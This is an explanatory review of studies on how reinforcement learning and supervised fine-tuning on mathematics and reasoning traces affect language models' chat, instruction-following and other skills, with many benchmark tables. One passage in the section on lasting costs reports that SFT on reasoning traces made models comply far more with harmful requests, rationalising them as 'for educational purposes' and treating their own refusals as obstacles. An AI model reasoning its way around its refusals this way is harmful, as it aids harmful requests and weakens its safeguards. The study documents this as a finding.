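The broader training improved reasoning in other subjects. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 39.5 after training on the full dataset and 35.6 after training on its mathematics questions alone. Ma and colleagues did not test chat, but Yin and colleagues ran Ma's 4-billion-parameter model, which also started from Qwen3-4B-Base, through the same chat benchmarks. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Ma's model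 had a pool of questions 46 times as large and took roughly 1,500 processor-hours to train, compared with about 21 for the copy trained on mathematics.

The two models also differ in training algorithm and settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Still, neither more questions nor more subjects seems to raise a verifier-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score much above 35. Gains from chat training had not levelled off. The model scored 34.8 with 1,000 chat prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, although the larger sets also meant more updates.

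### Chat training also improves mathematics

Transfer from chat to mathematics was stronger than transfer from mathematics to chat. The table compares the base model with two copies, one trained on mathematics with a verifier and the other trained on chat with a reward model.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics training | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
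| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.7 | 41.3 | 43.6 |
| AIME 2024–2026 (harder competition problems) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |

On MATH500, chat training produced 93% as much improvement as mathematics training, although only about 220 of its 5,000 prompts were mathematical. On AIME, it produced 61% as much. Little of the improvement on MATH500 came from better formatting. After chat training, the share of problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while the share with correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer fell only from 1.8% to 0.8%.

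Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model's scores may partly reflect whether reasoning is correct. In support of this, the model they trained on mathematics prompts with the reward model scored 78.8 on MATH500, even though the reward model was given no reference answers.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) found similar transfer in much stronger models. They first gave three models with 8 or 14 billion parameters extensive SFT, including on long reasoning traces. They then trained the models with a reward model on prompts that excluded mathematics and competitive programming. Scores still rose by 0.7 to 3.5 points on AIME 2025 and by 9 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming.

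Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter and less repetitive responses, which leave more room to finish a hard problem within the token limit. This explanation is plausible for models that write tens of thousands of tokens. It fits the smaller experiment less well, because the median MATH500 response there stayed close to the base model's 466 tokens after every kind of training. However, a minority of extremely long responses would have little effect on the median, so shortening those may have helped there as well.

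Bhaskar and colleagues also found that MATH500 scores rose after chat training in all eight of their comparisons that used GRPO after a warm start. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 21.8 points, but some of the improvement only recovered points lost in the warm start. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 45.2 to 28.8 after a warm start without traces, then rose to 50.6 with chat training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 74.6 to 54.0 and recovered only to 65.8. Models that wrote traces gained less, at most 4.6 points.

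### Combining the two kinds of training

Developers may want to combine the two kinds of training, since each has some advantage. Yin and colleagues trained a model on half mathematics and half chat, using one reward model for both. It scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Its chat score was 19.7 points higher than when they used the reward model on mathematics alone, and its mathematics score was almost as high.

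Replacing the reward model with a verifier for the mathematics half lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 46.5. According to the paper, the verifier helped a little with competition mathematics, raising MATH500 from 78.6 to 81.0 and AIME from 12.9 to 14.1. But the repeat of the reward-model run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, so this benefit may not be real.

Bhaskar and colleagues trained a warm-started Llama-3.1-8B on alternating batches of chat and mathematics, with a separate reward for each. The model writes a reasoning trace before it responds.

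| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

The mixture kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and most of the improvement on WildBench, but less than half on AlpacaEval 2. The runs were equally long, so the mixture had only half as many steps on chat as the chat run, which may explain part of the shortfall.

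A developer can also do one kind of training after the other. Yin and colleagues tried both orders, giving each stage the full 15 passes.

| Order | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Multi-domain, then chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then multi-domain | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

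Training on mathematics first gave the best MATH500 score of any run on this model, but it did not clearly improve the results of later chat training. After the same chat training, the model scored 12.4 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than a copy that had skipped mathematics, and about the same on Arena-Hard. Adding mathematics after chat lowered AlpacaEval 2 by 9 points and again left Arena-Hard about the same. The AlpacaEval 2 score of 61.2 for chat alone rose sharply in the last five passes and may be unusually high, so the true losses could be smaller. Still, neither order shows that mathematics training improves chat in a model that also gets chat training.

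### Models that can already chat

How much mathematics training improves chat depends heavily on the starting model. This table compares mathematics training with a verifier and chat training with a reward model across four starting models. The last column is the gain from mathematics training as a share of the gain from chat training.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Start | After mathematics | After chat | Share |
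|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after a warm start | AlpacaEval 2 | 29.7 | 28.5 | 52.3 | No gain |
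| Llama-3.1-8B after a warm start | WildBench | −1.6 | −1.8 | 38.1 | No gain |

The first three models come from Yin and colleagues. Their larger base model behaved much like the smaller one, and chat training again nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500, scoring 81.0 against 82.4. Yin and colleagues describe the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, because chat training with a reward model again did best. But mathematics training improved this model's chat performance very little, and much less than it had improved the base models'.

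The last model, from Bhaskar and colleagues, had already learned to respond to requests during its warm start. Mathematics training left its chat scores essentially unchanged. After the same training, the matching model without traces scored slightly worse on AlpacaEval 2, falling from 26.8 to 25.3, and slightly better on WildBench, rising from −10.6 to −7.4.

Both Llama models also improved only modestly at mathematics, by 3.2 and 5.9 points on MATH500, so there may have been little improvement to carry over to chat. This explanation can be checked against three models that Wang and colleagues trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems, after chat training and instruction-following practice. The two smaller models gained 7.9 and 6.7 points on AIME 2025, and the largest gained 1.0. Their Arena-Hard scores fell by 2.3, 1.0 and 0.9 points, which Wang and colleagues attribute mostly to variation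 between evaluations. These scores show no sign that the mathematics training improved chat, though the models already scored 86 to 90 on Arena-Hard and had little room to improve.

### Is the base model just learning to answer?

One explanation that fits most of these results is that mathematics training teaches a base model to treat a prompt as a request, answer it and stop. This would help with any kind of request, but a model that can already do it would have little left to gain. This is an inference, and none of these research groups tested it directly. To test it, researchers could give the same mathematics training to two copies of a base model, one of which had first received brief chat training that taught it only to respond, and compare how much each copy improved at conversation.

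The idea that narrow training can teach a model to respond to general requests predates most reasoning models. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-2-7B only on grade-school mathematics problems. They compared its responses to general requests with those of a copy trained on a broad set of instructions. The mathematics-trained model won 23.7% of the comparisons, while the base model won 2.4%. Training on poems worked about as well, but training on chess games produced no improvement.

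Hewitt and colleagues got a similar improvement without any training. They adjusted the base model's word probabilities with three handwritten rules, which made the model increasingly likely to end its response as the response got longer, discouraged repetition and shifted the probabilities of 15 words. This version won 24.4% of the time. Much of what a base model needs to respond to people therefore seems to be there already, and quite crude changes can bring it out.

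In the newer experiments, too, chat performance seems to have improved as the model learned the response format, after much of the improvement in mathematics. After mathematics training, 3.2% of Arena-Hard responses ran into the token limit, down from a quarter. After one pass over the mathematics problems, the model had made about half of its eventual gain on MATH500, but its AlpacaEval 2 score had fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 and its HumanEval score from 58.5 to 7.3. By the fifth pass, its AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.2 and its HumanEval score was 81.1. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learns the response format.

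Quite different kinds of training also brought Qwen3-4B-Base to about the same level. It scored between 29.9 and 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on mathematics with either reward, on multi-domain questions with a verifier, in the far larger General-Reasoner run, or on only 1,000 chat prompts. One would expect this if all of them taught the model to respond and only further training on more open-ended prompts improved it beyond that level.

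The mathematics model SimpleRL-Zoo also scores higher on chat benchmarks than its base model. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the base model at about 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and −66 on WildBench, whereas SimpleRL-Zoo scores 35.4 and 4.9. When they trained the same base model on chat, without a warm start or traces, it scored 48.4 and 13.4. The large improvement on WildBench suggests that base models improve in real conversations and not only on technical prompts.

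This explanation fits the SFT runs of Yin and colleagues less well. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions and another on 5,000 conversations. Training on conversations should teach a model to answer and stop, but that copy scored only 2.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.6 on Arena-Hard, below the base model on both. The mathematics copy scored 5.2 and 25.5. Either these copies learned to respond but responded badly, or reinforcement learning teaches something more than the habit of responding. This comparison can't show which is true, because SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in their other effects.

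The difference may also be due to model family, although two results are evidence against this. The untrained models in these experiments are all from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the two that gained least in the table are both Llama models. Yin and colleagues did not train a Llama base model because the one they considered does not follow instructions reliably. However, the models that Wang and colleagues trained also began as Qwen3 base models, as did the copy that received mathematics training after chat training, and none of them showed a clear improvement in chat from mathematics.

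Better reasoning may still help with some requests. Mathematics training reduced reasoning errors in Qwen3-4B-Base, and a model that makes fewer of them should be more useful for comparing loan offers or debugging a spreadsheet. This benefit is hard to separate on Arena-Hard from the effect of a base model learning to respond. The base models improved at both programming and Arena-Hard, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained less than 2 points on HumanEval and hardly improved on Arena-Hard.

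### How far the results extend

The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant, and the runs by Yin and colleagues and Bhaskar and colleagues were short. Larger models trained for much longer might transfer more of what they learn to conversation. The results at 4 and 8 billion parameters don't suggest that transfer increases with model size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

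Nearly all the chat scores come from single requests, and even in WildBench's longer conversations the model writes only the last reply. These experiments therefore can't show whether mathematics training helps a model remember what a user said earlier, ask a useful question or recover from a misunderstanding.

The models from Yin and colleagues had no thinking mode, so they can't show whether mathematics training would help more if it taught a model to write long reasoning traces and the model then used them in chat. The warm-started Llama did write traces and gained nothing, though its training was brief. The models from Wang and colleagues are closer to current reasoning models. Their mathematics training eventually allowed responses of up to 40,000 tokens, and they used their thinking mode on Arena-Hard, where they showed no benefit.

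## Why does imitating reasoning traces damage other skills more than reinforcement learning does?

Among released reasoning models, those whose skills outside mathematics declined most had learned by imitating another model's traces. Reinforcement learning on mathematics did much less harm, and it raised the chat scores of the base models that Yin and colleagues trained. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics often damages other skills, while reinforcement learning preserves or improves them. Their evidence for the damage is stronger than their evidence for the improvement. A later study found that longer training can undo much of the damage.

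### An audit of released models

Huan and colleagues evaluated over 20 open models on twelve tests. Four are mathematics, and four cover other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and healthcare exams). The paper calls the remaining four non-reasoning tests. One is IFEval, and these are the other three:

- CoQA asks a series of questions about a passage, in which later questions depend on earlier ones.
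- MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts.
- HaluEval asks whether a piece of text contains made-up information.

To express transfer as one number, the researchers defined a Transferability Index. For each group of tests $g$, they took the average relative change from the starting model:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b\in g}\left(\frac{s_b^{\mathrm{after}}}{s_b^{\mathrm{before}}}-1\right)$$

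Here $n_g$ is the number of tests in the group, and $s_b$ is the score on test $b$ before or after training. The index for non-reasoning tests divides their average change by the average change in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\mathrm{non}}=100\times\frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{non}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{math}}}$$

An index of +50 means that non-reasoning scores rose half as much as mathematics scores, in relative terms. A negative index means that non-reasoning scores fell.

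All nine models in the paper trained with SFT have a negative value on this index, from −3 to −166. Five of the six trained with reinforcement learning have a positive value, from +11 to +105, and the sixth has −7. Huan and colleagues found no such consistent pattern for model size or family, and concluded that the training method matters most.

But seven of the nine SFT models began as instruct models, which already followed instructions well, while all six reinforcement learning models began as base models. For example, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval after SFT, while SimpleRL-Zoo rose from 47.4 to 48.4 after reinforcement learning. Their final scores were nearly equal, but OpenThinker2-7B started more than 30 points higher, so its score had more room to drop.

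The index also behaves oddly when a starting score is very low. The highest value in the audit, +105, belongs to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that improved from 0.3 to 1.3 on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 on HaluEval. Its scores on IFEval and MC-TACO fell. In the opposite direction, DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 24 points on IFEval and 27 on HaluEval after reinforcement learning, yet its index is only −7 because its scores on AIME rose about five- to ninefold. (Its starting score on IFEval, 83.8, is surprisingly high for a base model, so the loss there may be smaller than it looks.)

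The models in one pair in the audit both started from Qwen3-14B-Base. Huan and colleagues trained one with SFT on the General-Reasoner questions and compared it with the one that Ma and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning. The SFT version scored 31.7 on IFEval, and the reinforcement learning version scored 72.0. Huan and colleagues report an index of +38.9 for the reinforcement learning version, but the individual scores they list give an index of −6.5. Reinforcement learning still did far better than SFT in this comparison, but it did not clearly improve on the base model.

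### The same problems, with and without imitation

For their controlled study, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies learned by SFT from solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, excluding any with a wrong final answer. One of these copies imitated solutions with reasoning traces, and the other imitated solutions written with thinking mode off. The third copy trained with GRPO for 140 steps, with a reward only for correct final answers. The SFT runs made one and a half passes over the problems, about the same number of updates as the GRPO run.

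| Test | Base model | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (average) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Non-reasoning (average) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

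Reinforcement learning did at least as well as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in mathematics and avoided SFT's losses elsewhere. In other kinds of reasoning, it led SFT with traces by about 6 points. The paper's table shows a lead of about 15 because it lists the reinforcement learning model's average as 60.0, but the model's four scores average 51.0. The table also lists 45.2 for SFT without traces, which should be 44.1.

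The claim that reinforcement learning improved the non-reasoning skills depends mainly on CoQA. In relative terms, the model's four mathematics scores rose by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 176%. Its non-reasoning scores rose by 182% on CoQA, 9% on MC-TACO, 1% on IFEval and 14% on HaluEval, an average of 52%. The reported index of about +29 is the second average as a percentage of the first. CoQA accounts for 88% of the non-reasoning gain because its score started at only 10.0. Without CoQA, the index would be about +5.

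The losses from SFT don't depend on CoQA in the same way. SFT with traces has an index of −41 with CoQA and −37 without it. But the index is a poor guide to which kind of SFT did more harm, because it divides by the gain in mathematics, and a small gain makes any loss look large. SFT without traces gained much less in mathematics, so its index is far worse (−250), even though its non-reasoning scores fell by less on average (45%, compared with 65%).

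### Did the models lose skills or just answer in the wrong format?

None of the four tests grades the quality of an open-ended response. CoQA is the most like a conversation, but its questions have short answers about a passage. MC-TACO and HaluEval test knowledge and judgement, and IFEval covers only instructions that a program can check. Together, the tests can show that training has damaged a skill that chat depends on, but not that a model writes better advice or a better email.

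Some of the losses may also come from how the researchers scored the responses. They ran the same tests on Alibaba's own Qwen3-14B, a finished chat model with a thinking mode. Turning on that mode lowered its IFEval score from 90.5 to 42.9, its CoQA score from 44.1 to 2.6 and its HaluEval score from 70.7 to 5.5. Switching modes doesn't change the model's parameters, so it had not lost the ability to do these tasks. The scoring software probably treated the trace as part of the answer. If so, the same error would have lowered the scores of the copy trained on traces, which are very similar.

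The HaluEval results support the same conclusion. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50. A score of 2 or 3 suggests that the scoring software could rarely find an answer in the expected form, and reveals little about whether the model can recognise made-up information. The base model's 10.0 on CoQA probably has a similar cause, since a model with 14 billion parameters should be able to answer simple questions about a passage. Reinforcement learning may have helped mostly by teaching the model to answer more directly, which would fit with other base models improving at chat after mathematics training.

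The drop in IFEval score after SFT without traces, from 69.2 to 41.4, is harder to attribute to long traces, because this copy of the model had not learned to write them.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The copy trained on traces instead began by discussing the task, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email. The copy trained with reinforcement learning wrote a usable email, but it repeated a sentence it should have left out and used an ordinary subject line instead of the bracketed title.

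### Learning from another model's text

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to whose text the model learns from. In SFT, another model has written the response, and training makes every token of it more likely. The average update points in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{teacher}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that would raise the response's probability fastest. If the student gives a token probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. The tokens the student finds most surprising therefore get the strongest push, whether or not they matter to the solution. Suppose the teacher begins each solution with "Okay, let's see", while the student would normally begin by defining a variable. SFT trains the student to adopt the teacher's opening, and because the same parameters produce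 its responses to every request, the habit can spread to emails and recipes.

In reinforcement learning, the responses come from the model itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $A(x,y)$ is positive if a response scores above the average of its group and negative if it scores below. Training can only reinforce responses that the model already writes some of the time, and most of the tokens in those responses were already likely. If a habit appears equally often in right and wrong solutions, training makes it more likely about as often as it makes it less likely, so the habit changes little. Training mainly shifts probability from the model's failed approaches to its successful ones.

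To test this explanation, the researchers measured how far each copy had moved from the base model. They first compared the models' next-token probabilities using KL divergence. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.283 after SFT without traces and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. On MATH500, the figures were 0.372 and 0.084. The reinforcement learning run stayed close to the base model even though it had no penalty for drifting.

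In the base model's ranking of possible next tokens, the tokens that the reinforcement learning model wrote were on average 0.98 places below the first choice, and those from the model trained by SFT without traces were 10.6 places below. In the resignation email, 14 tokens had shifted after reinforcement learning and 158 after SFT with traces, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These counts exaggerate the contrast because the SFT response was much longer, and the shifted tokens made up a similar share of each response.

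The third comparison is of the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent a prompt. Huan and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which these lists vary most. They projected the hidden states onto those directions, averaged the results across layers and measured how far the average moved during training. On mathematics prompts, it moved 8.5 units during reinforcement learning, 19.2 during SFT with traces and 21.4 during SFT without them.

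On the non-reasoning tests, however, the distance moved is a poor guide to the damage:

| Model | PCA shift | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT with traces | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT without traces | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 129.8 | 70.1 |

The first two models moved almost equally far from the base model, but one improved and the other lost more than half of its average score. Alibaba's model moved furthest and scored best. Moving away from a base model can't be harmful in itself, since every good chat model has done it.

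This evidence is also correlational. Reinforcement learning produced both less drift and better scores, but the experiment did not vary drift on its own to see whether the scores changed. The two methods also differed in ways that affect drift directly, including the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was 50 times higher for SFT. A fairer test would run SFT with a penalty that keeps it at the same KL divergence as reinforcement learning, then check whether its IFEval score still falls.

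The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* does more to separate the possible causes. It concludes that the damage depends on whether the model trains on text it generated itself (on-policy training), in supervised learning as well as reinforcement learning. On this account, a model can safely imitate its own correct solutions.

Some of the best evidence that another model's style causes harm comes from the reverse experiment, which trains models on chat and tests their mathematics. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training several chat models on other models' responses to everyday requests. Some of them became much worse at mathematics, even when the teacher was a stronger model. A little further training on chat responses that the student had written before the experiment recovered most of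 the loss. Those responses were unrelated to the mathematics tests, so the student had probably kept its mathematical ability but was reasoning badly in an unfamiliar style.

These experiments support Huan's general explanation more than its application to chat. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval, which tests the skill that Huan and colleagues found SFT to damage. The experiments also suggest that requiring "on-policy" data may be slightly too strict. When models were trained on text they had written after being told to talk like a pirate, they lost little except on IFEval, even though this text was far from their normal style.

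### Can longer training repair the damage?

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that many of the reported losses are temporary. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with traces from Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass, the model had improved a great deal at mathematics but scored below the base model on IFEval and AlpacaEval, much as Huan and colleagues had found. They removed the traces before scoring these two tests, so the drop is less likely to come from counting traces as part of the answer.

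The researchers then continued training for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics recovered and eventually exceeded the base model's. The IFEval score, for example, started at 64.2 and reached 68.9. Responses grew sharply longer at first and later became shorter, and they tended to be longest when scores were lowest. The researchers think a model first picks up the surface features of long reasoning, including its length, and only later learns to use that reasoning. Early in training, the model often wrote very long programming and science traces in which it repeatedly followed unproductive paths.

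By this account, Huan and colleagues may have stopped training during the dip. Their SFT runs made about 140 updates, compared with 640 in the longer runs, though those used smaller batches. Repetition also seems to matter. With 640 updates and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave an IFEval score of 63.4 and an AIME 2024 score of 61.7, while one pass over 20,000 problems gave 59.8 and 48.0. But after 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, scores fell broadly, even in mathematics.

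The training data also made a large difference. Ren and colleagues compared the solutions with traces against three alternatives: the same solutions without the traces, human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same problems, and traces for Countdown, a game where players combine a few numbers to reach a target. Each cell below gives the IFEval score, then the AlpacaEval score. The AlpacaEval score is an average from a reward model, not the usual win rate, so it can only be compared within the table. InternLM2.5-20B is a base model from a different family.

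| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.2 / 0.53 | 54.8 / −0.13 | 51.1 / −0.84 |
| Solutions with traces | 68.9 / 1.42 | 56.6 / 0.92 | 46.9 / 0.93 |
| Same solutions, no traces | 71.7 / 2.11 | 63.7 / 1.85 | 52.6 / 1.23 |
| Human-written solutions | 52.8 / −0.45 | 37.8 / −0.70 | 39.1 / −1.55 |
| Countdown with traces | 61.3 / 1.36 | 52.3 / 0.13 | 39.6 / 0.40 |

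SFT on mathematics raised AlpacaEval scores for all three models when the solutions came from Qwen3-32B, and lowered them when the solutions were written by people. The subject itself therefore can't explain the harm from the human-written set. The harm may come from the poor quality of the human-written solutions, as the researchers suggest, or from their unfamiliar style, since they differ from Qwen3-32B's solutions in both.

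Training the 14-billion-parameter model on traces from Countdown, a simple number game, raised its AlpacaEval score almost as much as training it on traces from real mathematics problems. This suggests that most of the improvement in chat has little to do with mathematical knowledge, and learning to answer and stop may be enough to explain the gain.

Ren's results for solutions without traces also contradict the idea that SFT must damage instruction following. When Huan and colleagues trained the same base model on solutions without traces from the same teacher, its IFEval score fell by 28 points, but in Ren's experiment it rose by 7.5. Ren's team trained for longer and used solutions that the teacher had written after thinking, and either difference could matter. The two teams also got different scores for the untrained base model (69.2 and 64.2 on IFEval, 35.7 and 54.7 on HaluEval), so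 a few points of any change may come from the evaluation settings.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model and problems, for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on the other tests were mixed. However, the two methods used different amounts of compute, and SFT had the advantage of correct solutions from a larger model. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) instead compares the methods when both use the same number of sampled solutions. SFT transferred as well as reinforcement learning, and better when its data also came from a careful mixture of sources.

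### The costs that remain

Even after eight passes, all three models in the table scored lower on both IFEval and AlpacaEval when they trained on solutions with traces than when they trained on the same solutions without them. The traces did improve reasoning, raising the 14-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 48.3 to 63.3. But if the goal is a better chat model, these results favour leaving the traces out.

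Recovery also depended on the model. InternLM2.5-20B finished 4 points below its starting score on IFEval. Among Qwen3 models, the 14-billion-parameter model benefited most, the 8- and 4-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse on every test. Smaller models also kept writing long responses late in training, which suggests they were still copying the appearance of reasoning.

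These models all started as base models, which had little chat ability to lose. Ren and colleagues chose base models to measure what a model gains from SFT separately from what an instruct model forgets. Most of the released models with large losses started as instruct models. Longer training may help those too, but a base model's recovery from a dip is weak evidence that an instruct model would regain skills its developer had trained much more extensively.

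The clearest lasting damage was to safety. Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests before and after training. SFT with traces made all three models much more likely to comply, while SFT on the same solutions without traces did much less damage. After training on traces, the 14-billion-parameter model often justified answering, for example by reasoning that the information was for educational purposes. A simple phrase detector found such reasoning in 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training without traces and 6.3% in the base model. The researchers suspect that long traces teach a general habit of persisting until a problem is solved, and that the model comes to treat its own refusal as another obstacle.

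## Does training a model to think before it chats help?

The traces in the last section's experiments came from mathematics and number puzzles, but researchers have also trained models to think before answering ordinary chat requests, rewarding them for the responses that follow. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this usually raised chat scores by a few points compared with a matched model that answered directly. Telling a model to think first without this training lowered its scores.

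### The view in 2024

When this work began, the evidence suggested that thinking in writing helped little outside mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between answering directly and using chain of thought, or prompting a model to reason step by step. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 points in logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

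The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets had similar results. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. When the researchers separated making a plan from carrying it out, they found that a plan alone rarely accounted for most of the benefit. Writing the steps down mainly helped models keep track of intermediate results. By this account, thinking should do little for most chat, because tasks like writing a condolence letter have no intermediate results to track.

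But few of these tests resembled chat, and most had multiple-choice or short answers. The main exception was BiGGen Bench, where models write full responses and a judge model scores them from 1 to 5. Scores improved slightly when Sprague and colleagues told models to plan each response. The judge saw only the response, not the plan. All these results come from prompting models to think. The researchers suggested that better training in chain of thought might make it useful for more tasks.

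### Judging thoughts by the responses they lead to

Soon afterwards, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to think about general requests. They had no good thoughts for it to imitate, because people rarely write down what they think before they answer, and they had no reward model that could judge a thought. Their method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), needs neither:

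1. The researchers give the model a request and tell it to write its thoughts before its response.
2. The model produces eight outputs, each with a thought and a response.
3. A judge scores the eight responses without seeing the thoughts.
4. The outputs with the best and worst responses become a preferred and a rejected example, with their thoughts included.
5. The researchers train the model on these pairs with DPO.

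They repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new requests in each. If the model writes better poems after thoughts that settle on a theme, training makes such thoughts more common. To keep responses from growing longer every round, the researchers standardised each response's score $s$ and length $\ell$ across the eight responses, then replaced the score with $s-\rho\,\ell$, where $\rho$ is usually between 0 and 0.5.

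The researchers tried two instructions for thinking. The general one didn't specify how the model should think, and the specific one required a draft response and an evaluation of the draft. They also trained a control model on the same requests with the same judge, but without thoughts.

Before training, both instructions lowered the model's score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 24.9 on AlpacaEval 2 when it answered directly, 17.3 with the general instruction and 16.4 with the specific one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large, also did worse when Bhaskar and colleagues told it to plan first. Its score fell from 42.0 to 21.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 16.3 to −14.5 on WildBench.

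Wu and colleagues attribute the harm to instruct models' extensive training in answering directly. Shorter responses may also have contributed. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses averaged 2,878 characters without thoughts, 1,717 with the general instruction to think and 1,300 with the specific one. A model told to think may use much of its output on thoughts that the user doesn't see, leaving a shorter response.

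On AlpacaEval 2, the thinking models still trailed the control after one round of training but were ahead by the third. The table gives each set-up's best score from any round. ArmoRM is a small reward model, and the Self-Taught Evaluator is a judge model with 70 billion parameters.

| Judge and requests | Instruction | AlpacaEval 2, control | AlpacaEval 2, thinking | Arena-Hard, control | Arena-Hard, thinking |
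|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, synthetic | General | 43.6 | 47.6 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| ArmoRM, synthetic | General | 48.1 | 51.1 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| ArmoRM, UltraFeedback | General | 48.4 | 50.2 | 33.0 | 31.8 |
| ArmoRM, UltraFeedback | Specific | 48.4 | 52.5 | 33.0 | 37.3 |

The thinking models beat the control in every comparison on AlpacaEval 2, by 1.8 to 4.1 points. On Arena-Hard, they lost two of the three comparisons that used the general instruction, so the paper's claim of better results on both benchmarks depends on the specific instruction. Choosing the best round also favors any model that had a lucky round. The score of 52.5 came in the third round, and in the fourth the same model scored 50.8, 2.4 points above the control. However, the Arena-Hard scores were not corrected for length, which may have put the thinking models at a disadvantage, because after one round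 their responses were still little more than half as long as the control's.

### Which requests benefited?

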